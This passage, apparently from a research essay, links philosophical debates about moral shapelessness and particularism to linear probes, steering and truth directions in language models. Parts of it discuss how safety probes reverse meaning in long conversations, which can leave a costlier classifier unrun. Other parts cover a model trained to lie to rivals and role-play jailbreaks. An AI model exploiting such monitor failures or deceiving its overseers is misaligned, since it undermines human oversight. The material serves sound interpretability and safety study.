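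Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that a pattern too complex for language or thought is still a pattern, so complexity alone doesn't make a term shapeless. He also distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the shapelessness thesis. The weaker version says that no non-moral pattern is part of a moral term's meaning, so someone could understand "cruel" perfectly without knowing of one. The stronger version says that cruel acts share no non-moral pattern at all, even one that further inquiry might uncover. Only the stronger version threatens geometric descriptions, because researchers who report a direction for cruelty don't claim it is part of the word's meaning.

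The usual evidence for shapelessness is that no non-moral description seems to capture everything a moral term applies to. In examples that Väyrynen quotes, it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or leave a person off a guest list by mistake, but the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. It is hard to say what separates these cases without using the word "cruel". Väyrynen replies that many terms unrelated to value are just as hard to describe in other terms. Philosophers have also struggled to define "horse" and "red" independently. Image classifiers still learn to recognise horses, so a network need not have a definition of a concept to learn it.

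In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who accepts shapelessness must also accept a radical form of holism and particularism. Väyrynen doubts this, because a moral term could appear in several rules that hold other things being equal, even if the features in those rules have nothing in common. For example, one rule might be that humiliating people is usually cruel, and another that abandoning them is.

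In one sense, nearly everyone in the debate also accepts that a pattern exists. Most philosophers agree that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. A list of complete non-moral descriptions of every possible right act, joined by "or", would therefore pick out exactly the right acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides refuse to call this list a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. It resembles a method that makes every case its own paradigm, which can reproduce any set of verdicts. A useful pattern has to be compact enough for someone to learn from some cases and apply to others.

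### A network trained on moral cases

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without principles, an idea similar to Churchland's account of moral learning. In 2013 Guarini examined this idea using a small network called the Moral Case Classifier. It has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 units store a copy of the hidden units' previous state as a short-term memory.

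The network receives each case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and then a motive or consequence. Its vocabulary covers two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained it on 59 cases to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones, and tested it on 267 more. He also trained it to classify each case before it was complete, which sped up learning and sometimes succeeded where training on complete cases had failed.

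Each complete case gives a point in the 24-dimensional space of the middle layer. Guarini found the directions along which the 326 points varied most. The first direction separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved cases towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved them towards the permissible end.

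The idea of an imposed burden comes from a thought experiment by Thomson, in which kidnappers connect you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die to escape such a burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. When he tested the features separately, the network classified killing as impermissible, and it classified escaping a burden as permissible when a meaningless placeholder replaced the action. So the two features seem to make separate and opposite contributions.

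Guarini thinks this counts against two strong forms of holism. In the stronger form, which he calls ultra holism, killing to escape a burden contributes only as an indivisible whole. If so, we could not explain why killing and escape each shift cases in a consistent direction, or why some cases lie closer together than others. In the other form, extreme holism, features can contribute separately but have no default direction outside a particular case. A learner could then carry nothing over from old cases to new ones and would have to store each verdict individually.

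Dancy's own holism is more moderate because it gives features default directions that context can reverse. Guarini prefers rules that specify which way a feature counts, subject to conditions that enable or disable it. Such a rule can guide reasoning only if its list of conditions is short enough for people to use. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper on similar networks, calls this property surveyability.

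The argument that a learner must carry something over is persuasive, but it doesn't depend on the network, whose behaviour is weaker evidence about morality. Guarini chose which verdicts to train it on, so its internal space may reflect regularities in his choices. Some of its inputs, such as "innocents", already have moral content. The output unit also takes a weighted sum of the middle layer, so training pushes permissible and impermissible cases apart in that layer, however complicated the relation between facts and verdicts is.

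In another result, the network classified a case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, even though the case was closer to the permissible cluster by Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to a cluster's own spread. Guarini infers that escape outweighs killing in the middle layer and that the output weights reverse the balance, but a difference in spread between the clusters could be a simpler explanation. Suppose the permissible cases centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and the impermissible cases centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A case at 7 is 2.3 standard deviations from the permissible centre and 3 from the impermissible one, so it counts as closer to the permissible cluster although it is nearer to the impermissible centre in ordinary distance.

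### Two facts and no direction

Each of Guarini's features pushed cases in a consistent direction, but even a norm that depends on only a few facts can have features that don't. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common drug is lethal. If the person is a toxicologist who needs the figure for work, disclosing it is right and withholding it is wrong. Both judgments reverse if the person is in a suicidal crisis.

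Let $d$ be 1 if the reply discloses the dose and 0 if it withholds it. Let $c$ be 1 if the person is in crisis and 0 if the person is a toxicologist. Now suppose that some weighted sum $w_1d+w_2c$ is above a threshold $t$ for right replies and below it for wrong ones. The four cases then require

$$\begin{aligned}
w_1 &> t && \text{(disclosing to the toxicologist is right)}\\
w_2 &> t && \text{(withholding from the person in crisis is right)}\\
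w_1+w_2 &< t && \text{(disclosing to the person in crisis is wrong)}\\
0 &< t && \text{(withholding from the toxicologist is wrong)}
\end{aligned}$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $w_1+w_2>2t$, and adding the last two gives $w_1+w_2<2t$. These contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold can work. This is one of the two labellings of these four points that no line can separate. A difference of means also fails, because the right replies, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have the same average as the wrong replies, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so their difference is zero and gives no direction.

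Adding the product $dc$ as a third feature solves the problem, because $dc$ is 1 only when the reply discloses the dose to a person in crisis.

| Reply | Person | $d$ | $c$ | $dc$ | $d+c-2dc$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Toxicologist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Right |
| Withhold | Toxicologist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Wrong |
| Disclose | In crisis | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Wrong |
| Withhold | In crisis | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Right |

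A threshold of 0.5 on the score now sorts all four cases. In the three-dimensional space, the score measures projection along the direction of (1, 1, −2). It also equals $c+(1-2c)d$, so disclosure adds 1 for the toxicologist and subtracts 1 for the person in crisis. Disclosure therefore counts in opposite directions in the two contexts, as holists say reasons can, and this short formula describes exactly how.

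According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Selim Berker argues that particularists must deny that any finite formula combines the reasons in a case into a verdict. He thinks they then can't explain what it means for a reason to count in favour of an act. The lethal-dose norm doesn't force anyone to deny that such a formula exists, because its own formula is finite, even though it isn't a weighted sum of the original facts.

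A generalist might say that $d$ and $c$ were the wrong facts to start with. Disclosure matters because it can endanger someone or meet a legitimate need. If one coordinate records whether a reply endangers the person and another records whether it frustrates a legitimate need, both can always count against the reply, and a weighted sum is enough. W. D. Ross also thought that variable reasons derive from a core of invariable ones. But the danger is $dc$ and the frustrated need is $(1-d)(1-c)$, so the new coordinates already contain the interaction between $d$ and $c$. Holists also doubt that the core is invariable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

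### Verdicts computed in earlier layers

A network can compute the product. Suppose one unit in an early layer computes $u=\max(0,\,d+c-1)$. When $d$ and $c$ are 0 or 1, $u$ is 1 only if both are 1, so it equals $dc$. The next layer can then compute $v=d+c-2u$, which is 1 for right replies and 0 for wrong ones. A linear probe can decode the verdict perfectly from $v$, though it can't from $d$ and $c$. Because the earlier layer computes the product, the verdict has a direction in the later layer even though the norm isn't linear in the facts.

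So a holist can be right that no fixed weighting of the facts gives a network's verdicts, even when a researcher correctly finds that a late layer represents the verdict linearly, along a direction for rightness. The direction may also be useful, because a developer could read $v$ before the network replies, or change it if later layers use it to choose the reply.

But the direction doesn't show why the network reached its verdict. A second network might detect whether a request contains the term "LD50" (the dose that kills half of a group of test animals) instead of whether the person is in crisis. If all the toxicologists in its training examples use the term and nobody in crisis does, it will give the same verdicts as the first network on those examples. The two networks could even have identical verdict directions. But if a toxicologist in crisis asked for the LD50, the second network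 would approve disclosure and the first would not. Measuring the late direction more precisely wouldn't reveal the problem. A researcher would have to trace how earlier layers compute $v$ or test a new combination of facts.

Steering along the verdict direction can also change the judgment without changing the facts that should determine it. For disclosure to a person in crisis, $v$ is 0. Adding 1 to $v$ makes the later layers treat the reply as right, although the person is still in crisis and the information is just as dangerous. Raising an internal score for rightness therefore doesn't by itself improve the network's conduct.

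If a network applied moral words to new cases as well as people do, it would give some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Its weights would be a finite description of a pattern that extends beyond its training examples, even if nobody could state the pattern simply. McDowell could reply that the network had learned people's reactions from its training text, so its success wouldn't show that an outsider could find the pattern without sharing their outlook. A verdict direction doesn't settle this dispute, because it would look the same whichever side was right.

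### Testing a direction in a second context

If a researcher finds a direction for rightness in one context, the obvious next step is to test it in another. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call the resulting measure cross-condition generalisation performance. They train a linear probe on some conditions, test it on the rest, and average the accuracy over the possible choices of training and test conditions. An ordinary held-out test instead uses new examples of the same conditions as the training set.

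The measure was developed for recordings from monkeys' brains. The monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the pictures earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed without warning. Once the monkeys had experienced the change with one or more pictures, they did better than chance on pictures they hadn't yet seen under the new rules, so they had apparently inferred which set of rules was in force. To test whether neurons represented the rule set in a general form, a researcher could train a probe on rewarded conditions and test it on unrewarded ones.

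If the activity for each condition lies at a random location, a probe trained on all the conditions can still classify new trials, but one trained only on the rewarded conditions will do no better than chance on the unrewarded ones. If four conditions form a square, with the rule set along one side and reward along the other, the direction learned for each still works when the other changes. But a linear probe can't separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, as in the lethal-dose example. Bending the square out of its plane can make them separable while both directions still work. Bernardi and colleagues found this combination of generality and flexibility in the hippocampus and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex.

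Too much bending can weaken generalisation. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* illustrates this with points on a ring. A probe that learns to separate the top from the bottom on the left side of the ring also works well on the right side if the ring is flat, but less well if the ring twists through extra dimensions.

In the lethal-dose example, a researcher might train a difference-of-means probe on the toxicologist cases alone. With $dc$ as the third coordinate, the right reply is at (1, 0, 0) and the wrong one at (0, 0, 0), so the probe's direction is (1, 0, 0), with a boundary at 0.5. For the person in crisis, the right reply is at (0, 1, 0) and projects to 0, while the wrong reply is at (1, 1, 1) and projects to 1. The probe therefore misclassifies both, even though another direction in the same space classifies all four replies correctly.

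Suppose a later layer has activations $(d,\,c,\,mv)$, where $v$ is the verdict and $m$ is how strongly the layer represents it. The toxicologist cases give the difference of means $(1,0,m)$. With this vector left unscaled, the right reply scores $1+m^2$ and the wrong one scores 0, so the boundary is at $(1+m^2)/2$. In the crisis cases, the right reply scores $m^2$ and the wrong one scores 1, so the probe classifies both correctly if $m$ is greater than 1 and both incorrectly if it is less than 1. Every right reply in the toxicologist cases discloses the dose and every wrong one withholds it, so a probe built from them can't separate rightness from disclosure and follows whichever the layer represents more strongly.

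An accuracy near zero is more informative here than one near 50%. It suggests that the direction carries over to the new context but with the opposite meaning, whereas a random arrangement would give about 50%. Researchers should report the accuracy for each pair of contexts, because an average of 50% could also come from perfect transfer between some contexts and complete reversal between others.

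Tests of safety probes on held-out datasets follow similar logic, but those datasets differ in topic and wording as well as in the kind of harm. A better test of a norm would keep the request the same and change only the fact that reverses the verdict, such as who is asking. Conversations with language models allow many such tests, since later messages can reveal facts that change what an earlier request means. The result still depends on which contexts are tested. The network that relies on "LD50" would pass as long as toxicologists used the term and people in crisis didn't, and it would fail only when a test included toxicologists who didn't use the term or people in crisis who did.

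## Directions whose meaning changes during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that an answer can move from one side of a "factuality" direction to the other during a conversation, even though nothing in the conversation makes the answer more or less true. This differs from cases where a later message changes what the model ought to say, as when a toxicologist who asks about a lethal dose turns out to be in crisis.

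### Fitting and scoring the directions

Their main experiments use Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google. They had a language model write yes/no questions on basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This makes "yes" right as often as "no", so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "yes".

The researchers gave Gemma each question with both possible answers and recorded the activation at the answer token. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and tested it on the rest. They fitted an "ethics" direction to questions about ethics in the same way. Because they supplied the answers, they could measure how Gemma represents an answer it would not have given.

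If $\phi(q,a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the right and wrong answers, the margin is

$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\big[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\big]$$

If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one scores −3, the question adds their difference, 5, to the margin. If a conversation then changes the scores to −4 and −1, the probe classifies both answers as non-factual, and the question adds −3 because the wrong answer now scores higher. Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin, which is useful because one of the conversations lowered the scores of right and wrong answers alike.

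### Opposite day

The simplest test used a short scripted conversation. The user declares "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then gives two false answers, including that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. Before the script, the factuality direction separated right and wrong answers cleanly. The separation shrank after the instruction and reversed after the examples, so that wrong answers scored higher. The ethics direction also reversed, and both results appeared in a second model, Qwen3 14B. Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99% to 12%.

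Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction they had found represented the answer the model is supposed to give, which is usually the factual one. So they refitted the factuality probe on questions with and without the opposite-day script, labelled by the actual facts in both cases.

This makes the probe more robust, but it could still follow the expected answer. Let $e$ be 1 if the context calls for an answer and −1 if it doesn't, and let $o$ be 1 on opposite day and 0 otherwise. An answer is factual when $e(1-2o)=e-2eo$ equals 1. If a layer represents both $e$ and the product $eo$, a probe that gives them weights of 1 and −2 labels every training example correctly. In any other conversation, $o$ is 0 and the probe's score is just $e$. Lampinen and colleagues don't test whether Gemma computes such a product, but passing the opposite-day test doesn't rule this out.

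### Conversations that reverse the direction

The researchers tested the refitted direction on two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as if it had. The table gives the percentage of questions Gemma answered correctly.

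| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

Similarly, the factuality margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The original direction, fitted without opposite day, gave similar results, so refitting made little difference here.

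The chakras result is clearer than the one about consciousness, because the researchers count "no" as the factual answer when they ask a model whether it has conscious experiences, and some philosophers would dispute that. The general questions may also look stable partly because the researchers chose the layer, in part, by how well the probe classified general questions after these same conversations. But the probe did worse on topic questions than on general ones at every layer where it worked.

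A developer could easily miss this pattern, because the probe would still work on a few science questions asked in the middle of the chakras conversation. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), developers mostly use probes that need little compute to decide when to run a classifier that needs more. If the probe has reversed, the classifier may never run.

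Because replaying someone else's conversation may seem artificial, Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The margin reversed again. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change, so the problem may grow with model size. All these results come from a handful of conversations, partly because each one needs its own set of questions.

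### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung as Gemma took each side in turn. The researchers also added a correction to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks for a review of the conversation and the model criticises its earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions then moved most of the way back, without becoming clearly positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions fell, although Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly. The margin can therefore change a good deal without a matching change in the model's answers.

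Stories had much less effect. Gemma's representations of questions about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed after it apparently wrote a story on that subject. A story about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious changed its representations somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation did. Reading about a false claim is evidently not enough to reverse the direction. The comparison is loose, though, because the stories and conversations differ in content as well as in framing. A closer control would put the chakras conversation, word for word, inside a story.

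Lampinen and colleagues steered the model with a separate direction, fitted at the token before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "yes". Without a prior conversation, adding this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation it still made "yes" more likely. A steering vector tested in one long conversation may therefore have a different effect in another. Because this direction comes from a different position in the text than the factuality direction, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the factuality direction affects the model's answers.

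### What the direction might track

The direction could track whatever answer the conversation calls for, or what the model's current character would sincerely assert. Or the conversation could have changed the model's own assessment, so that it now represents claims about chakras much as it represents facts about sound.

Suppose a model plays either a healer who sincerely believes in a useless cure or a con artist who sells it knowing it is useless. In both roles, the expected answer is that the cure works. A direction that reverses for both characters tracks the expected answer, and one that reverses only for the healer tracks the character's view. If the model's own assessment changed, the model should keep defending the cure and reasoning as if it works after the scene ends.

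The original direction reverses on opposite day, which suggests that it tracks the expected answer rather than the character's view, since someone playing that game doesn't believe what they say. The swings during the debate are evidence against a lasting change of assessment, and Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations fit whatever role the model is playing. But each debater sincerely holds the view that the debate calls for, so the debate can't show whether the direction tracks the character's view or the expected answer.

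A reversed probe also doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With rivals the two answers are opposites, so the probe's AUC for the truth and its AUC for the expected answer must sum to 1.

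In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained on allies had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was therefore easy to recover, though perhaps only because the prompt stated the bit and the model kept a copy. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Researchers could run a similar test on the chakras conversation by training a probe on some chakra questions asked after the conversation, labelled by the facts, and testing it on others. If the probe succeeded, it would show that the model still distinguishes true claims about chakras from false ones.

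In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked more directly for changes in what models assess as true. They had models play historical figures and compared falsehoods the figure would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an aether, with falsehoods the figure would have rejected. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones 1, training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05. Prompting also changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth. By comparison, training that made the model broadly malicious raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

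A prompt that says "you are Darwin" makes the pretence explicit, as the stories did, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. With prompting, the falsehoods that each of the 15 figures believed still scored higher than the falsehoods that figure would have rejected. So a character's views can partly influence the representation of truth without determining it.

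After a more intensive form of character training, Llama defended its character's false beliefs 62% of the time when someone questioned them, slightly more often than the malicious model defended its claims (56%). Yet those beliefs had moved by only 0.12 on the truth scale. A model can apparently defend a position firmly while its representation of the facts changes little, so its behaviour under challenge is not enough to show how much that representation has changed.

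The direction might also respond to repetition. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged to later turns. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B the same question again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions. The score also rose when the model switched to a correct answer and fell when it switched to a wrong one, as a truth probe's score should. The rise for repeated errors did not replicate on new questions in four of the other models. Still, characters in long conversations often repeat themselves, so it would be worth checking whether repetition affects the direction.

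### Context that should change the reading

A truth probe should respond to some kinds of context. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of sentences such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet". The second sentence describes a picture that the model can't see, so the first is a good reason to assign the second a higher probability. The paper also used school science questions, with relevant facts as the premises.

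The probes gave answers higher probabilities when the premises supported them and lower probabilities when the premises contradicted them. For Llama 2 7B, one probe trained without premises gave science answers an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone, 0.78 after premises that supported them, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted them. But irrelevant premises also changed the probabilities, by about 90% as much as relevant ones, ignoring the direction of the change. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced this to 58%, which is still high because irrelevant premises should have no effect.

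Schouten and colleagues also moved the representation of a premise towards "false" along the probe's direction. Measured along the same direction, conclusions that depended on the premise became up to about ten percentage points less probable. This suggests that the model's inferences from the text depend partly on this direction. A shift along it can therefore be part of ordinary reasoning, and a direction that ignored context would be less useful.

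The direction itself can also turn. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) computed two truth vectors for each statement, one with accompanying text and one without. The angle between them was larger when the text contradicted what the model had learned in training than when it agreed. If the direction turned, a fixed probe's score would change, but we couldn't tell from the score alone whether the direction or the statement's representation had moved.

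### The persona as context

If the model's character affects the reading, measuring that character separately would help. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's ordinary replies. The result, the Assistant Axis, measures how close a model is to its default character as a helpful assistant. Steering away from it made models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories.

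In simulated conversations, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user also pressed the model about its nature in the consciousness conversation that reversed Gemma's factuality direction. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. So the model's character seems to depend mainly on the current message, which is consistent with the rapid swings in the argument between two models.

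Distance from the Assistant along a single axis doesn't show which character a model has drifted towards. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. The two would presumably also disagree about which claims are true. Adjusting a reading for the character would require more dimensions of Lu and colleagues' persona space, where between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles.

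### Fitting one direction across many contexts

The reversals may occur because researchers have fitted their directions to too few contexts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including empirical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but performed close to chance when the model was flattering a user or had been told to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all these cases worked well on all of them. So a general direction may exist even if a particular direction fails in a new context.

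But the general direction was worse for steering. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly reduced its performance. Jayabahu found a similar result in the game with allies and rivals, where steering along the direction that decoded the truth perfectly made at most 2 in 1,000 of the lying Gemma model's answers truthful. A direction may keep its meaning across contexts partly because it doesn't determine the model's output.

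It is also hard to know when the training contexts are varied enough. Lampinen and colleagues added one training context in which the true answer differs from the expected one, and the direction still reversed in the next conversation they tried. As with cross-condition generalisation, the only real test is a context that was not used to fit the direction.

### Letting the reading depend on context

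The alternative is to accept that a direction's meaning depends on context and to adjust for it. Conditional steering does this for interventions. The method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) compares an activation with a "condition" vector and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses the condition to choose the sign, steering one way when the model seems to be reading a valid argument and the opposite way when the argument seems invalid. This raised one small model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. A similar correction could in principle handle the chakras conversation, where the same push had the opposite effect.

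The condition vector is also a direction, so its meaning could change with context too. The refusal method is also highly sensitive to the chosen layer and threshold. Fitting a new direction for each context can itself create apparent changes in meaning. Jayabahu compared refitted probes with one fixed probe on 14 versions of a prompt that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, and found that much of the apparent change came from the refitting. The refitted probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

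Lu and colleagues instead try to stop the context from changing so much. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum $\tau$ for the projection on the Assistant Axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0)$$

If $\tau$ is 3, an activation with a projection of 4 stays the same, and one with a projection of 1 gains $2v$. The cap keeps activations within a single half-space, whereas the safety polytope combines several. Applying the cap across several layers cut harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The chosen threshold is close to the average for ordinary Assistant replies, so the method probably alters many harmless replies too. Applying the cap during the chakras conversation would show whether the factuality margin still reverses.

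Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace part of the problem to sparse autoencoders. The usual training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token, which amounts to assuming that the active latents at one position are independent of those at another. In real text, the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variation in an activation. Lubana and colleagues therefore split each activation into two parts:

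$$x_t = x_{\text{predictable},t} + x_{\text{novel},t}$$

An attention mechanism estimates the predictable part of each activation from earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes the rest. The method reconstructs activations about as well as ordinary autoencoders do. In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time, while the latents of ordinary autoencoders changed abruptly. This is promising for tracking a slowly changing role, but the evidence comes largely from two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances. The method also leaves open how a role should alter the reading of factuality or ethics.

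### How much of the simplicity survives

A direction is attractive because one list of numbers gives a reading anywhere. Suppose the reading depends on a feature of the context, $c$:

$$\text{score}=h\cdot u+c\,(h\cdot w)$$

If someone supplies $c$, say 1 for role-play and 0 otherwise, there are two directions, $u$ and $u+w$, and the boundary is flat in each context. If $c$ is computed from the same activation, for example as a projection $h\cdot k$, the score includes $(h\cdot k)(h\cdot w)$. This term multiplies coordinates of $h$, so the boundary is generally curved and no single direction describes it.

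The description could still be short. Ten features of a conversation can occur in 1,024 combinations, but if each feature just reverses the reading, ten detectors and a rule for counting reversals are enough to cover them all. If every conversation needs its own direction, the description is more like a list of individual verdicts, which neither side of the debate about particularism would call a principle. Lampinen and colleagues studied too few conversations to show which is closer to the truth.

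These results show even less about values, because the ethics direction was tested only in opposite-day conversations. Reversals are also harder to judge for values than for facts, because a probe for rightness should sometimes reverse, as in the lethal dose case. Researchers would need to compare conversations like that one with others in which only the model's role changes and the verdict should stay the same.

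## Norms built from parts: negation, exceptions and several values at once

Some rules have explicit exceptions. Suppose a hospital lets a doctor share a patient's record with a colleague unless the patient objected, but allows sharing in an emergency even then. To apply this rule, a model has to distinguish "the patient objected" from "the patient did not object" (negation), and recognise that the record must stay private only if the patient objected and there is no emergency (conjunction). It also has to rank the exceptions, so that an emergency overrides an objection, and keep track of who did what, because an objection from the colleague doesn't count.

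### Ranking the exceptions

A flat boundary can represent ranked exceptions. Suppose a doctor may share a patient's record unless the patient objected, but an emergency overrides the objection. Let $o$ be 1 if the patient objected and $e$ be 1 if there is an emergency, with each 0 otherwise. The doctor may then share the record whenever $1-2o+4e$ is positive.

| Patient objected | Emergency | Score | Doctor may share |
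|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | −1 | No |
| No | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | Yes |

Unlike the lethal-dose norm, this rule has a direction in the space of its own facts. The same method works for longer chains of exceptions. If a court order can seal a record even in an emergency, the order gets a weight of −8. Each weight is larger in magnitude than all the lower-ranking ones combined (8 > 4 + 2 + 1), so the highest-ranking fact present determines the sign of the total.

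The weights double with every exception, however, so the tenth exception has 1,024 times the weight of the default. An error of 0.001 in reading the tenth fact would shift the score by about as much as the default contributes. Each fact also has to be represented as either present or absent. If a model represented an angry objection three times as strongly as a polite one, the score in an emergency would be 1 − 6 + 4 = −1, and the model would withhold the record from the emergency team because the patient was angry. An earlier layer would have to turn the strength of the objection into a yes or no.

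### Keeping track of who objected

Adding the vectors for several concepts loses information about which role each concept plays. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give the example of a duck and a capybara, whose vectors have the same sum whichever animal sits on the other. Likewise, the vectors for "patient", "colleague" and "objected" have the same sum whether the patient or the colleague objected.

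One remedy that Wattenberg and Viégas survey is to multiply each vector by a matrix that marks its role before adding them. If $x$ stands for the person who objected and $y$ for the person whose record it is, the pair becomes

$$r = Ax + By$$

Suppose Ben is (1, 0) and Carl is (0, 1). Let $A$ copy the objector's vector into the first two of four coordinates, and let $B$ copy the owner's vector into the last two. Then $r$ is (1, 0, 0, 1) if Ben objects and the record is Carl's, and (0, 1, 1, 0) if they swap roles. A network wouldn't need to reserve coordinates for each role. In a space with many dimensions, random matrices that preserve length send the same feature to nearly perpendicular directions, so a probe can read a property of the objector with little interference from the owner. Applying the matrices repeatedly can represent a tree, which might suit an exception nested inside another.

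Under the hospital's rule, an objection counts only if the objector and the owner are the same person. It counts when Ben or Carl fills both roles, but not when they fill one each. This is the same pattern as in the lethal-dose example, so even with the roles separated, no weighted sum of the four coordinates can pick out the objections that count. A later layer has to compare the roles, for instance by computing $x \cdot y$, which is 1 for the same person and 0 for different people.

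Other mechanisms link separate tokens. A token's activation could include a pointer to the position of a related token, or two related tokens could carry the same identifier. Wattenberg and Viégas cite evidence from Feng and Steinhardt that language models use such identifiers. Identifiers would make it easy to check whether two mentions refer to the same person. But they could be arbitrary and change from one text to the next, so a probe trained on many texts might find no consistent pattern.

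A tensor representation instead stores every product of an entry of $x$ with an entry of $y$, as the matrix $xy^{\top}$. Multiplying this matrix by $y$ recovers $x$, apart from its length. But if each vector has 4,096 entries, the matrix has almost 17 million, so a network would have to compress it. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence on whether real networks do anything similar.

Role matrices could also mislead researchers who look for features one at a time. If $v$ is the vector for a property, the network would contain both $Av$ and $Bv$, and a sparse autoencoder might list these "echo" features as two unrelated latents. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous word to each word's activation. A toxicity probe trained on the activations of a harmless last word would detect only the echo of the word before it. Subtracting that echo would leave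 the current word's toxicity in place, so the probe's direction would steer poorly even if the probe classified well. This is a conjecture, but it could plausibly explain some of the gaps between how well a direction decodes a property and how well it steers it.

### Negation and truth probes

Truth probes provide the best measurements of how directions behave under logical operations, because people agree on which simple factual statements are true. In 2024 the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann reported that classifiers trained to recognise true statements failed on negated versions of those statements. A classifier that had learned truth should have given "Paris is not in Australia" a high score.

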